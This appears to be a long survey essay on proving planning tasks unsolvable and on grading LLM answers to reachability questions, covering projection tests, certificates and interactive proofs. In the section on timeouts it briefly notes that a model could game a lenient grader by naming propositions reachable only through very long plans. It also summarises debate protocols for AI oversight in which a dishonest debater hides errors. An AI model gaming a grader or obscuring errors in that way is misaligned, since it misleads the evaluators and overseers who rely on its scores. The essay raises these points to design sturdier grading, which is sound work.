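Most planner research has aimed at finding plans. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) ran 29 planners from the competitions of 1998 to 2023 on modern computers and counted the tasks each solved within 30 minutes. Fast Forward, from 2000, solved 537, and Levitron, from 2023, solved 953. A planner can improve on this measure without getting better at showing that no plan exists. Some planners give up completeness for speed. One of the two searches in C3, a planner from 2008, skips parts of the state space, so a plan may exist even if that search ends without finding one.

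### Looking at a few variables at a time

Bäckström, Jonsson and Ståhlberg (2013), in *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency*, complained that every task in the planning competitions so far had a solution. They proposed a test for unsolvable tasks. It describes a state using variables that can each take several values. For example, the position of car c0 can be l0, l1 or on board.

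The test keeps a few variables and deletes all the others from the preconditions, effects and goal. The resulting smaller task is called a projection. Any plan for the original task also works in the projection, so if the projection has no plan, neither does the original. The test tries every set of one variable, then every set of two, and so on up to k. With n variables of at most d values each, there are "n choose k" sets of size k, and each projection has at most dᵏ states, so the test takes polynomial time for any fixed k.

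One of their examples has two separate road networks. In the first, a truck that can carry one package has to take two packages down a one-way road, which is impossible because it can't come back for the second. In the other, a second truck has to deliver eight packages among eight locations, which is easy. But that truck and its packages can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, and a planner that searches whole states may go through them all. The projection test needs only four variables and found the contradiction in about a tenth of a second.

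The test was tried on six unsolvable tasks, with limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. In the Grid task, a robot needs keys that are each locked in a room that another of the keys opens.

| Method | Tasks detected, out of 6 | Time on Grid |
|---|---|---|
| projections of up to k variables | 6 | 32 seconds |
| tests on pairs and larger sets of propositions | 4 | 8 seconds with pairs |
| iPDB, which selects promising projections | 3 | 2 seconds |
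| breadth-first search | 1 | 10 seconds |
| Fast Downward, two versions | 1 | 17 and 19 minutes |
| LAMA | 1 | 26 minutes |
| Fast Forward | 0 | over 30 minutes |

The planners at the bottom of the table estimate how close each state is to the goal. On Grid, these estimates only slowed them down, and plain breadth-first search was about a hundred times faster than the better version of Fast Downward. Six tasks, some written for this experiment, are too few to rank the methods in general, but they show that a planner's success at finding plans poorly predicts how well it will confirm correct answers.

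The projection test misses many unsolvable tasks when k is small. Suppose an action in the five-car ferry task required c0 and c1 to be on board together, and one variable records whether the ferry is empty. If a projection leaves out any car, debarking that car no longer requires it to be on board. The ferry can then become "empty" at any time and take on another car. Only a projection with all five cars and the "empty" variable rules out the action, so k has to be 6 in a task with 7 variables. With twenty cars, k has to be 21 in a task with 22 variables.

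Mutexes, sets of propositions that can't all be true together, can make the projection test more effective. If a mutex rules out two cars being on board together, projecting onto c0 and c1 alone is enough. Bäckström and colleagues tested projection with mutexes in the blocks world, using the impossible goal of block A on B and B on A. Without mutexes, the projection test handled 4 blocks but ran out of memory with 8. Adding mutexes let it handle 64 blocks in about five minutes. The pair test from the previous section handled 16 blocks in 28.5 seconds but reached the time limit with 32.

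### The 2016 unsolvability competition

Bäckström and colleagues also suggested a competition track with both solvable and unsolvable tasks. In *Unplannability IPC Track*, Muise and Lipovetzky (2015) argued for one, citing a similar contest for programs that prove logical formulas unsatisfiable. The Unsolvability International Planning Competition followed in 2016.

Planners had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory for each task and had to print "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown". They earned points only for recognizing unsolvable tasks. The organizers included solvable tasks too, preferably hard ones, so that a planner could not win by printing "unsolvable" whenever it failed to find a plan. A single false "unsolvable" disqualified a planner for the whole domain.

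The winner was Aidos, which runs several methods in turn. Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Downward Aidos*, reran it and its components after the competition:

| Method | How it rules out plans | Tasks solved, out of 455 |
|---|---|---|
| breadth-first search | visits all reachable states | 174 |
| dead-end pattern databases | uses projections to find states from which the goal is unreachable, and skips these states during a search | 193 to 195 |
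| dead-end potentials | finds a numerical quantity that makes the goal impossible | 234 |
| resource detection | finds a limited supply, such as fuel, that is too small for any plan | 34 |
| Aidos 1, which combines the last three | | 263 |

Some of the 455 tasks are solvable, so not all of the 192 that Aidos 1 left unsolved are failures. Every method in the table first used the pair test to simplify the tasks. Without it, Aidos 1 solved 243 tasks and breadth-first search 137.

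A dead-end potential assigns each state a number, the sum of the weights of the facts true in it. If no action can lower this number, and the starting state has a higher number than every goal state, the goal is unreachable. Solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, finds suitable weights if they exist.

A pebble puzzle from the competition shows why this can work well. Three pebbles occupy the corner of a square grid, at positions (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A move replaces a pebble at (x, y) with one at (x + 1, y) and one at (x, y + 1), provided both squares are empty. The goal is to clear the three starting squares. We give a pebble at (x, y) the weight 1/2ˣ⁺ʸ. Each move replaces one pebble with two of half the weight, so the total never changes. It starts at 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. On an infinite grid, pebbles on all the other squares would also total 2, so on a finite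 grid they total less. A state with the corner empty therefore has a total below 2, and no sequence of moves can reach it.

This argument takes a few lines for a grid of any size, while the number of states grows very quickly as the grid grows. Potentials solved all 23 tasks of this kind, and breadth-first search solved 6. The order was different in other domains, such as cave diving, where breadth-first search solved 8 tasks, potentials solved 7, and Aidos 3, a version with an automatically chosen schedule, solved the most with 10.

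Another entrant, described in *Adapting h++ for Proving Plan Non-Existence* (Haslum, 2016), started with the delete relaxation and made it stricter each time it found a relaxed plan that failed in the real task. If the task has no plan, the relaxation eventually has none either, but it can become exponentially large before then.

The way Aidos divides its time may be more useful to a grader than its final score. Aidos 1 first runs potentials for one second and pattern databases for four, because these often prove a task unsolvable almost immediately, and then starts the longer runs. In tests before the competition, potentials solved no further tasks after 100 seconds, and resource detection solved none after 420 seconds. Switching to another method may therefore settle more answers than raising the time limit for one.

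### What a timeout should score

If a grader takes a missing plan as proof that none exists, an answer to a reachability question scores 1 whenever the planner times out. A model could exploit this by naming propositions that only very long plans reach, such as "bit 60 is 1" in the binary counter. Scores would also depend on the computer, since a slower machine finds fewer plans before the timeout and would therefore give models higher scores.

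Scoring timeouts as 0 avoids rewarding wrong answers, but some correct answers also score 0. In the blocks-world task with 16 blocks, for example, breadth-first search ran out of memory while the pair test succeeded. A model that correctly named an action with those impossible preconditions would score 0 or 1 depending on which method the grader used. The rule would also favor models that give answers that are easy to prove, such as that the ferry can't sail from a location to itself, over models that give answers that are harder to prove.

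Crashes need the same care, because a grader that checks only whether the output contains a plan can't distinguish a crash from a proof that no plan exists. During the competition, Aidos crashed on some tasks in one domain because of a translation error.

The grader can avoid these problems by returning one of three verdicts:

- **correct**, if it has established that no plan exists;
- **incorrect**, if it has found a plan;
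- **undecided**, if it stopped before establishing either.

These match the three outputs in the competition. (The conditions are different for next-action questions, as explained below.) ACPBench Hard has something similar in its stored data, a "maybe" list for next-action questions, but its final scores are only 0 or 1. Later analyses inherit this restriction. For instance, *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) studies models' planning abilities with a table that records each of the 1,040 questions as solved or not solved, so it can't record an undecided answer.

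### Score intervals

Suppose a model answers n questions, of which c answers are correct and u are undecided. If all the undecided answers are wrong, its accuracy is c/n. If all are right, it is (c + u)/n. The true accuracy lies between the two:

c/n ≤ accuracy ≤ (c + u)/n.

OpenAI's o1-preview answered 16 of the 130 action questions correctly, or 12.3%. Kokel and colleagues do not report any undecided answers. If six other answers had been undecided, the interval would run from 12.3% (16/130) to 16.9% (22/130). GPT-OSS-120B had the best score on these questions, 13%, which corresponds to 17 correct answers. Because it leads by only one answer, even two undecided answers from o1-preview would make it unclear which model scored higher.

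Leaving out the undecided answers and reporting 16/124, or 12.9%, assumes that the undecided answers are correct about as often as the rest. They are probably correct more often, because wrong answers often have short plans that a planner finds quickly. But they could also be mostly wrong answers with very long plans. The interval doesn't depend on an assumption about how many of them are correct.

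The order of two models can be known even when their intervals overlap. Suppose model A has 20 correct answers, model B has 16, and each has six undecided ones. Their intervals are 15.4% to 20.0% and 12.3% to 16.9%, which overlap. But if the six undecided answers are the same for both models and respond to the same six questions, each verdict will apply to both, so A will stay four answers ahead. A comparison of models should therefore consider which answers are undecided as well as how many.

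The interval covers only the uncertainty from unfinished grading, not the uncertainty about how the model would do on a different set of 130 questions. More planner time can narrow the interval, and any verdict reached later stays valid, so a benchmark's maintainers can publish the undecided answers and let others try them with different planners. They should also publish the planner's version and its time and memory limits, because these determine which answers remain undecided.

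### An order of checks

A grader can leave fewer answers undecided by starting with checks that take little time:

| Check | Verdict it can give | Example |
|---|---|---|
| whether the answer names a proposition or action of the task | incorrect | `(sail c0 l1)` |
| stored answers | correct or incorrect | `(sail l0 l0)` |
| delete relaxation | correct | `(sail l1 l1)` |
| pair test | correct | stacking a block on itself |
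| short search for a plan | incorrect | `(debark c0 l1)` |
| longer run with methods for unsolvable tasks | correct | an action that needs three cars on a ferry with room for two |

If none of these settles the answer within the limit, it is undecided. The treatment of `(sail c0 l1)` depends on a rule that ACPBench Hard does not give for reachability questions, so a benchmark that uses the first check should state that rule in the question.

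Each check returns a verdict only once it has established that verdict, so the order of the checks can affect the grading time but never turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. The two searches can also run in parallel, which avoids spending the whole limit looking for a plan that does not exist.

The same order works for landmark questions once the grader has changed the task as described earlier. The grader has to adapt the order for next-action questions, because a plan of the right length confirms those answers instead of refuting them.

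### Limiting the number of steps

Benchmark writers can ask for a proposition that cannot become true *within k actions*, instead of limiting the planner. If k is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the task, any wrong answer has a short witness, which is a sequence of at most k actions that makes the proposition true. Deciding whether an answer is correct is then in coNP, whereas the original problem is PSPACE-complete.

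It is also coNP-complete, because a slightly modified version of Bylander's encoding reduces 3-SAT to the opposite question. Each variable starts with an "unset" fact. Choosing a value for the variable requires that fact and deletes it, which replaces Bylander's negative preconditions. A final action requires every clause to be marked and adds a proposition g. With v variables and m clauses, g can become true within v + m + 1 actions exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

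The limit on k must be polynomial. A task with n propositions never needs a plan of 2ⁿ or more actions, so with k = 2ⁿ the bounded question would be the same as the original one.

A grader can give the bounded question to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a logical formula. The formula has one variable for each proposition at each moment and one for each action at each step. It states that:

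- the first state is s₀;
- at most one action happens at each step;
- an action's preconditions are true before it and its effects hold after it;
- nothing else changes;
- the named proposition is true at some point.

The five-car ferry task with k = 5 has 18 propositions at 6 moments and 22 usable actions at 5 steps, which gives 218 variables. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, those values describe a plan. If it proves that no such values exist, the proposition is unreachable within five actions. The solver can still reach a time limit, since coNP-complete problems can also be hard, but the formula's size is known in advance.

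The bounded question has different correct answers, however. In the five-car task, every eligible proposition is reachable, so the answer to the original question is "None". The answers to the bounded question depend on k:

| k | Propositions that cannot become true within k actions |
|---|---|
| 2 | c4 on board; c0, c1 or c3 at l1; c4 at l0 |
| 3 | c0, c1 or c3 at l1; c4 at l0 |
| 4 | c4 at l0 |
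| 5 or more | none |

With k = 4, a model has to work out that bringing c4 to l0 takes five actions. This tests whether it can judge distances, and a model could be good at that without being good at recognizing propositions that can never become true, or vice versa. In the twenty-bit counter, "bit 20 is 1" is a correct answer for k = 1,000 even though the bit eventually becomes 1.

The two questions are certain to have the same answer if someone has proved that k actions are enough to reach anything reachable. In the ferry domain with two locations, five are enough for any reachable proposition or action, so a grader could use k = 5 and keep the original question. The next-action test also fits this method without changing its meaning, since it already depends on whether a plan of a fixed length, h\*(s) − 1, exists after the model's action.

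Two entrants in the 2016 competition extended bounded checks to prove that no plan of any length exists. Korovin and Suda's iProverPlan uses k-induction, which adds a second proof that if the goal has been false for k steps in a row, it will also be false at the next step. Balyo and Suda's Reachlunch begins with a depth-first search and then uses property-directed reachability, a method from hardware verification. This method keeps a description of the states that might be reachable after one step, after two steps and so on, and refines these descriptions whenever they allow a path that doesn't exist. If two successive descriptions become identical and exclude the goal, further steps can't lead to a state outside them, so no plan exists. Either method can still run out of time.

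### Choosing easier tasks

The benchmark can also keep the original question if it contains only tasks that a program can settle. One way to ensure this is to limit the number of reachable states. The five-car task has 224, and a limit of ten million would still allow ferry tasks with 18 cars but exclude the one with 20. Exhaustive search could then grade every answer, and the computation required would be known before any model was tested. The worst-case complexity of planning would no longer matter for grading, but the benchmark could not show how well models handle larger tasks.

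Alternatively, benchmark writers can choose domains in which a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether a plan exists, such as many of those that Helmert analyzed. This allows much larger tasks, but somebody has to write a separate algorithm for each domain, prove it correct, and make sure it covers the unusual goals that come up in grading. This restriction also excludes tasks in which actions interfere in irregular ways, where reachability is hardest to judge.

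### Language models as judges

Some benchmarks avoid using planners during grading by having a language model grade the answers. In *ActionReasoningBench*, Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) asked models about the results of up to 19 consecutive actions, for example which properties of an object hold afterwards. Their test set included 1,303 questions with free-form answers, which Llama 3.1 70B graded. People graded the answers to questions about indirect effects of actions. The researchers considered human grading highly accurate but too slow for the whole set. Llama 3.1 70B was also one of the models they tested, so it graded its own answers.

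The amount of computation such a judge needs is easy to predict because it reads one answer and writes one verdict, however long the shortest plan is. Kokel and colleagues nevertheless call this kind of grading "not quite robust" and use programs instead.

The method suits ActionReasoningBench better than it would suit questions about unreachability. A program can compute the state after 19 given actions in polynomial time, so the correct answer is available beforehand and the judge mainly has to recognize it in different words. If a model names a proposition missing from the stored answers of ACPBench Hard, the judge has no correct verdict to compare with and must work out whether the proposition is reachable. Llama 3.1 70B answered only 28% of the benchmark's reachability questions and 2% of its action questions correctly. Judging an answer is a different task from finding one, and newer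 models are much stronger, but their error rates as judges would still have to be measured.

Even a low error rate can distort the scores when most answers are wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. With 16 correct and 114 wrong answers, it would accept 14.4 of the correct ones and 5.7 of the wrong ones on average. The measured accuracy would be 15.5% instead of 12.3%. If α is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and β the share of correct answers that it rejects, one can estimate the true accuracy p from the measured accuracy q:

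p = (q − α)/(1 − α − β).

One can estimate α and β by giving the judge a sample of answers that a planner has already settled. But a grader with a planner needs the judge only for answers the planner could not settle. These are likely to be harder, so the judge may make more mistakes on them than on the sample. Its error rates may also differ between tested models, for example if it is more likely to accept answers with long explanations, and then a single correction would not make the scores comparable.

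A language model can still help without deciding the verdict. It could extract the final answer from a long reply, whereas the ACPBench Hard parser takes the first expression of the right form. People can check a sample of these extractions without solving any planning problem. The model could also propose a plan for the grader to execute, or weights like those in the pebble puzzle for a program to check. A mistake in these proposals would waste time but could not produce a wrong score.

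## Proofs of unreachability that can be checked separately

Another program can check a plan by executing it, but a planner that reports that no plan exists usually prints only that verdict, which could be the result of a bug. A grader can avoid relying on the planner by requiring a certificate of unreachability, which is a proof that a separate, simpler program checks.

### Inductive invariants

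Most of these proofs use an inductive invariant, a property φ of states that meets three conditions:

- φ is true in the initial state.
- If φ is true in a state, it is also true after any action applicable there.
- φ is false in every goal state.

The first two conditions imply that φ is true in every reachable state. The third implies that none of these states is a goal state.

In the five-car ferry task, suppose we want to prove that "the ferry is empty" and "c0 is on the ferry" are never true together. The goal is then this pair of propositions. Let φ be the property that exactly one of six propositions is true: "the ferry is empty", "c0 is on the ferry", and the same for c1, c2, c3 and c4. At the start only "c2 is on the ferry" is true, so φ holds. The three kinds of action preserve it:

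| Action | What φ implies beforehand | What is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| board car c | the ferry must be empty, so no car is on it | only "c is on the ferry" |
| debark car c | c must be on the ferry, so no other car is, and "empty" is false | only "the ferry is empty" |
| sail | one of the six is true | the same one, since sailing changes only the ferry's location |

A goal state would make two of the six true, so φ is false there and the pair is unreachable. The same proof works for any number of cars.

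The claim itself, that the ferry is never empty with c0 on board, cannot serve as the invariant. It is true in every reachable state, but it fails the second condition because it also holds in a state with both c0 and c1 on board, and debarking c1 there would make the ferry "empty" while c0 stayed on it. No sequence of actions leads to such a state, but we cannot assume this in the proof. The stronger claim about all six propositions is easier to prove because it excludes that state.

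An invariant can also hold in far more states than are reachable. With twenty cars, 23 million states are reachable, but φ holds in about 92 trillion, including states in which a car is in two places at once. The description of φ is short because it does not specify where the cars on land are.

The methods from earlier sections all produce invariants. For the delete relaxation, φ is the condition that every proposition missing from the final set is false. For `(sail l1 l1)`, the condition that `(not-eq l1 l1)` is false is enough, since no action adds it. For the pair test, φ is the condition that no missing pair has both its propositions true.

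### Certificates for unsolvable tasks

*Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) turned this idea into a file format with its own checker. The planner writes a formula that describes a set of states, and the checker tests the three conditions, checking the second separately for each action.

The checker cannot accept just any formula, because deciding whether one logical formula follows from another is coNP-complete. Eriksson and colleagues therefore use three restricted kinds for which the tests take polynomial time:

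- binary decision diagrams (BDDs);
- Horn formulas, lists of conditions that each contain at most one proposition without a "not";
- 2-CNF formulas, lists of conditions that each mention at most two propositions.

The ferry proof uses the slightly weaker property that *at most* one of the six propositions is true. This property consists of fifteen conditions of the form "not both a and b", so it is both a Horn formula and a 2-CNF formula. The checker must test each condition against 24 actions, for a total of 360 small tests. With twenty cars there are 210 conditions and 84 actions, or 17,640 tests, still far fewer than the number of reachable states.

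A planner that searches with a heuristic explores some states and discards others after showing that the goal is unreachable from them. Its certificate lists each explored state as its own set and adds an invariant for each discarded state. For each listed set and each action, the checker confirms that all the resulting states lie in a single listed set, so it never has to combine the sets into one large formula.

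Eriksson and colleagues extended Fast Downward to produce certificates and tested it on 702 unsolvable tasks, using two ways of recognizing states from which the goal is unreachable. The planner had 30 minutes per task and the checker had four hours.

| Method | Tasks proved unsolvable, without certificates | With certificates | Certificates confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| hmax, based on the delete relaxation | 212 | 136 | 123 |
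| merge-and-shrink, based on a smaller copy of the task | 223 | 191 | 155 |

The planner produced 36% fewer proofs with hmax and 14% fewer with merge-and-shrink when it had to write certificates. It lost none on sliding-tile puzzles, but on NoMystery, a transport domain with limited fuel, its proofs with hmax fell from 54 to 20, of which the checker confirmed 16. Checking time grew only slightly faster than the size of the certificate. This was an unoptimized first implementation, so a mature version would probably lose fewer proofs.

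In 2018, the same researchers replaced the single invariant with a proof system. The planner now writes a series of statements, such as "no plan passes through any state in set X", and derives each from earlier ones by fixed rules. The planner can rule out X by one of these rules if X contains no goal state and every action from X leads back into X or into a set already ruled out. A single proof can combine results from different methods. In 2020, Eriksson and Helmert extended certification to property-directed reachability, which Reachlunch used in the 2016 competition.

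### Experience with SAT solvers and hardware

SAT solvers have produced such proofs for longer. If a formula is satisfiable, the solver prints values that satisfy it. If not, it prints a list of further conditions that ends in a contradiction, and a checker can justify each condition from the formula and the earlier ones. *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking* (Helmert and Schindler, 2026) notes that the SAT Competition has required these proofs since 2013. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* (Koops, 2025) reports that writing a proof adds about 10% or less to the solving time, and that checking it takes up to about ten times as long as solving. A grader could use these proofs directly for the bounded question from the previous section, whether a proposition can become true within k actions.

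The Hardware Model Checking Competition tests programs that decide whether a circuit can reach a forbidden state. It first required certificates in 2024. Helmert and Schindler report that the checker found 21 invalid certificates, and that more teams took part than in earlier years despite the extra work. An invalid certificate means that the submission hasn't proved its verdict, though the verdict may still be correct.

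Hardware certificates contain an invariant but no proof that it meets the conditions, so the checker has to find that proof, which is a coNP-complete problem but has been manageable in practice. The newer planning certificates described below include the proofs, so checking them takes polynomial time. Helmert and Schindler show how to translate the invariant from such a planning certificate into a hardware certificate, which would let a grader use the hardware community's checkers.

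Both kinds of proof apply only to the formula that the checker receives, so someone still has to ensure that the formula represents the original problem. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) describes this weakness in its own method for proving that a program is as small as possible. To save work, its formula leaves out some programs because of symmetry. The SAT proof shows that the formula has no solution, but not that leaving those programs out was justified.

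Wang and Abdulaziz deal with this problem for temporal planning, in which actions take time and can overlap. In their running example, someone has to mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches. If every match burns out before a fuse can be mended, there is no plan. Their system translates the problem into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and runs an existing, unverified model checker on them. A separate program, which has been proved correct, then checks the model checker's certificate. Wang and Abdulaziz also proved the translation correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and closed gaps in earlier informal arguments. The tasks in ACPBench Hard have no durations, but a grader could divide the work in the same way, with an efficient, untrusted planner between two small verified programs.

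One can also verify the planner itself. In *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026) set out to do this for a planner based on heuristic search. With a verified planner, the grader needs no certificates, but the proof covers only that planner, and changes to its code may require new proofs.

### Certificates for optimal plans

Next-action questions depend on the length of an optimal plan, so a grader also needs proofs that no *shorter* plan exists. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, provide them by adding cost to the invariant. Their φ is a property of a state together with the cost of reaching it, where each action has a cost (1 if one only counts actions). To show that no plan costs less than some bound B, the certificate contains φ and proofs of three lemmas:

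- **Initial state lemma:** φ holds for the initial state at cost 0.
- **Inductivity lemma:** if φ holds for a state at some cost, it holds for the next state at that cost plus the cost of the action, as long as the total stays below B.
- **Goal lemma:** if φ holds for a goal state at some cost, that cost is at least B.

The same format can prove that no plan exists. A solvable task with n propositions has a plan of fewer than 2ⁿ actions, so if each action costs 1, a certificate for B = 2ⁿ rules out every plan. The certificate stores costs in binary, so even this bound needs only about n bits.

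The proofs use pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. In the ferry task, the fifteen conditions become a single constraint requiring at least five of the six propositions to be false. A proof derives new constraints by simple arithmetic, and the checker only has to confirm each step. For example, adding x + y ≥ 1, y + z ≥ 1 and x + z ≥ 1 gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 gives x + y + z ≥ 1.5, and since the left side is a whole number, it must be at least 2.

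Inequalities suit arguments about quantities, such as the one for the pebble puzzle in the previous section. Multiplying the pebbles' weights by a power of 2 makes them whole numbers, so a single constraint can express the claim that their total never falls below its starting value. The invariant must also include the condition that no square is both occupied and marked as empty.

The next-action example from the section on grading shows how a proof about cost works. The empty ferry is at l1, c3 must go from l1 to l0, and c0 must go from l0 to l1. Let q be the number of actions that these two cars still need, counted separately. For c0, this is:

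- 3 if it is at l0 (board, sail, debark);
- 2 if it is on the ferry at l0;
- 1 if it is on the ferry at l1;
- 0 if it is at l1.

The count for c3 is the same with the locations swapped. No action lowers q by more than 1, because boarding or debarking affects only one car, and a voyage that brings one car closer to its destination would take the other further away if both were on board.

The invariant is that the cost so far plus q is at least 6. It must also include the condition that the ferry and both cars are each in exactly one place. At the start the cost is 0 and q is 6. Each action adds 1 to the cost and lowers q by at most 1, so the sum never falls. In a goal state q is 0, so the cost is at least 6. This proves that the stored value h\*(s) = 6 is not too high, and the six-action plan shows that it is not too low.

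The grader can use the same invariant for the model's answer:

| Model's answer | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| board c3 at l1 | a plan with five more actions | 1 |
| sail to l0 | q is still 6, so no plan with five more actions exists | 0 |
| board c2 at l1 | q is still 6, so no plan with five more actions exists | 0 |

A planner can write such certificates while it searches. Dold and colleagues show this for A\*, the most common algorithm for optimal planning. A\* keeps a queue of states that it has reached but not yet explored. For each one, it adds the cost so far to a heuristic estimate that never exceeds the true remaining cost, and it explores the state with the lowest sum first. They make three changes:

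1. When A\* explores a state, it records that state and its cost in the proof.
2. When A\* asks the heuristic for an estimate, the heuristic also supplies an invariant that proves the estimate is not too high.
3. When A\* finds a plan, it fills in the plan's cost as B, which it could not know earlier, and combines the records into φ.

The result is inductive because every action from an explored state leads either to another explored state, at no less than the cost recorded for that state, or to a state still in the queue. The heuristic has proved that continuing from any queued state would cost at least B in total.

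Dold and colleagues work out the details for hmax and for pattern databases, which store exact distances in a simplified task. They argue that writing the proof increases the running time by only a constant factor, but their paper contains no experiments. Results from other uses of pseudo-Boolean proofs suggest that this factor could be large. Koops, Le Berre and colleagues (2025) report that writing the proofs could slow earlier solvers more than tenfold, and that checking could take about a thousand times as long as solving. They developed a much faster system for optimization problems. According to *The Refutation Gap*, they describe its overhead as close to that of SAT solving. These results don't establish how fast a planner would be.

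The format's reliability is better established. In *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, Traytel (2026) proved in Isabelle that a valid certificate for B guarantees that every plan costs at least B. He points out that testing rarely reveals a bug that makes a planner report a suboptimal plan as optimal, since the plan still works. His formalization doesn't cover the length of the proofs, so it doesn't establish the constant factor. According to *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, the project's page in the Archive of Formal Proofs, Traytel steered Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash through the part of the formalization up to this theorem, and Claude Fable 5 completed the rest with little interaction.

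### Certificates from the benchmark or from the model

Checking a certificate takes time polynomial in its length, but that length can be exponential in the size of the task. Certificates don't help with answers that the planner cannot settle, because a run that reaches its time limit leaves no proof to check.

Certificates are most useful for verdicts a planner has already produced. A benchmark's maintainers could write each certificate once and publish it with the stored answers. For the twenty-car action question, the file would contain a short plan for each of the 82 reachable actions and a one-line invariant for each of the two unreachable ones. Anyone could then confirm all 84 verdicts without a planner. The maintainers could do the same for a shared cache of verdicts. They could also combine the invariants for several propositions into one per question, since Eriksson and colleagues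 prove that the states satisfying two invariants at once also form an inductive set. The model's task would stay the same, so the scores would still measure the same thing.

The benchmark could instead require the model to write the certificate by naming a proposition and an invariant. The grader would never need a planner, no wrong answer could score 1, and no answer would be undecided. But the score would measure whether a model can write proofs in a particular format as well as whether it can recognize what is unreachable. For instance, a model might know that an action is impossible because it requires the ferry to be empty with c0 on board. If its invariant said only that the ferry is never in that state, it would score 0, because that fact alone is not inductive. The requirement would also favor propositions with short proofs over equally correct ones with long proofs.

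To support the answer "None", the model would instead have to show that every proposition is reachable. In the five-car task, the sequence of eighteen actions from the section on stored answers would be enough.

If the certificate is optional, the original question stays the same. The grader checks an invariant if the model supplies one and runs a planner only if the invariant is missing or fails. The model isn't penalized for a failed invariant. Maintainers who also want to measure proof writing can report the share of answers with valid certificates as a separate score.

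### Interactive proofs

A conversation between a prover and a checker can be much shorter than a certificate, which has to contain the whole argument. The theorem that IP = PSPACE implies that the prover can convince the checker of any true claim of unreachability by answering random questions. Adi Shamir proved the theorem in 1990, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan.

The method turns logical formulas into arithmetic, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. In the false formula from the first section, "there is a y such that for every x exactly one of x and y is true", the condition "exactly one of x and y is true" becomes x + y − 2xy, which is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. "For every x" becomes the product of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which is y(1 − y). "There is a y" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the values of y(1 − y) at y = 0 and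 y = 1. Both are 0, so the whole formula has the value 0.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the value is 1. The checker asks for the polynomial in y that remains after the step for x. The correct one, y(1 − y), would show that the claim is false, so the prover has to send a different polynomial f. The checker then picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify f(r). Two different polynomials of degree 2 or less agree in at most two places. If the checker picks r from about a billion numbers (the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime), the probability that f(r) happens to be correct is at most two in a billion. Otherwise, the prover has to defend another false claim, with r in place of y. The checker removes x in the same way and then computes x + y − 2xy itself for the random numbers, and the result doesn't match the prover's last claim unless the prover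 was lucky in one of the steps.

Longer formulas need extra steps to keep the polynomials' degree low, but the number of rounds stays polynomial. To apply the method to planning, one can write Savitch's halving procedure as a formula of this kind: there is a halfway state such that, for each of the two halves, there is another halfway state, and so on. With twenty propositions, the formula has about a thousand variables.

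The original protocols are impractical because their provers use naive algorithms that are too slow even for small formulas. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner, Esparza and Majumdar, 2023) presents a protocol whose prover uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs), as practical solvers do. Answering the checker's questions increases the prover's running time by only a constant factor. The protocol's implementation, blic, was competitive with leading solvers on standard collections of quantified formulas. The checker's running time was negligible, and its probability of accepting a false claim was at most 10⁻¹⁰.

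These experiments did not include planning tasks. A planner that uses BDDs can already write an ordinary certificate when its diagrams are small. An interactive protocol would help when the prover can still handle the diagrams but the checker cannot, because the checker never has to read them. However, a benchmark could not simply publish the conversation as proof, because readers would have to trust that the questions were random.

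The halving procedure can also settle a dispute between two provers, one claiming that P is reachable and the other that it is not. The first names a final state in which P is true and a state halfway along the plan. The second picks the half that it considers impossible, and the first then names a halfway state for that half. After at most n rounds, only one action is left, and the judge checks whether it leads from one state to the other. For "bit 60 is 1" in the binary counter, this replaces a plan of about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ actions with about sixty rounds. If P is unreachable, at least one half is impossible in every round, so the second prover can always win, but only if it can tell which one.

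Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that people could supervise AI systems through contests of this kind, in which two systems argue before a human judge. They note that with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE. The result assumes that both debaters can find the best arguments, however much computation this takes, and that the judge decides the last step correctly. Later work weakens the first assumption. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomial computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more. A dishonest debater can still break a false claim into so many parts that the honest one can't find the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the same researchers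 give a protocol in which the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that small errors in estimating the parts don't change the conclusion much. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that for anything debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits logarithmic in the size of the problem.

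## What scores on reachability questions measure

Kokel and colleagues tested fifteen models on ACPBench Hard. The table gives the percentage accuracy of nine of them on the four question types that can require a planner run, with 130 questions per type. Each prompt included two solved examples, and the output limit was 4,000 tokens for the two GPT-OSS models and 1,000 for the others.

| Model | Released | Reachability | Action reachability | Landmarks | Next action |
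|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 32 | 1 | 29 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 33 | 0 | 6 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 26 | 4 | 15 | 48 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 60 | 6 | 38 | 64 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 66 | 12 | 56 | 80 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 32 | 5 | 12 | 47 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 24 | 1 | 20 | 36 |
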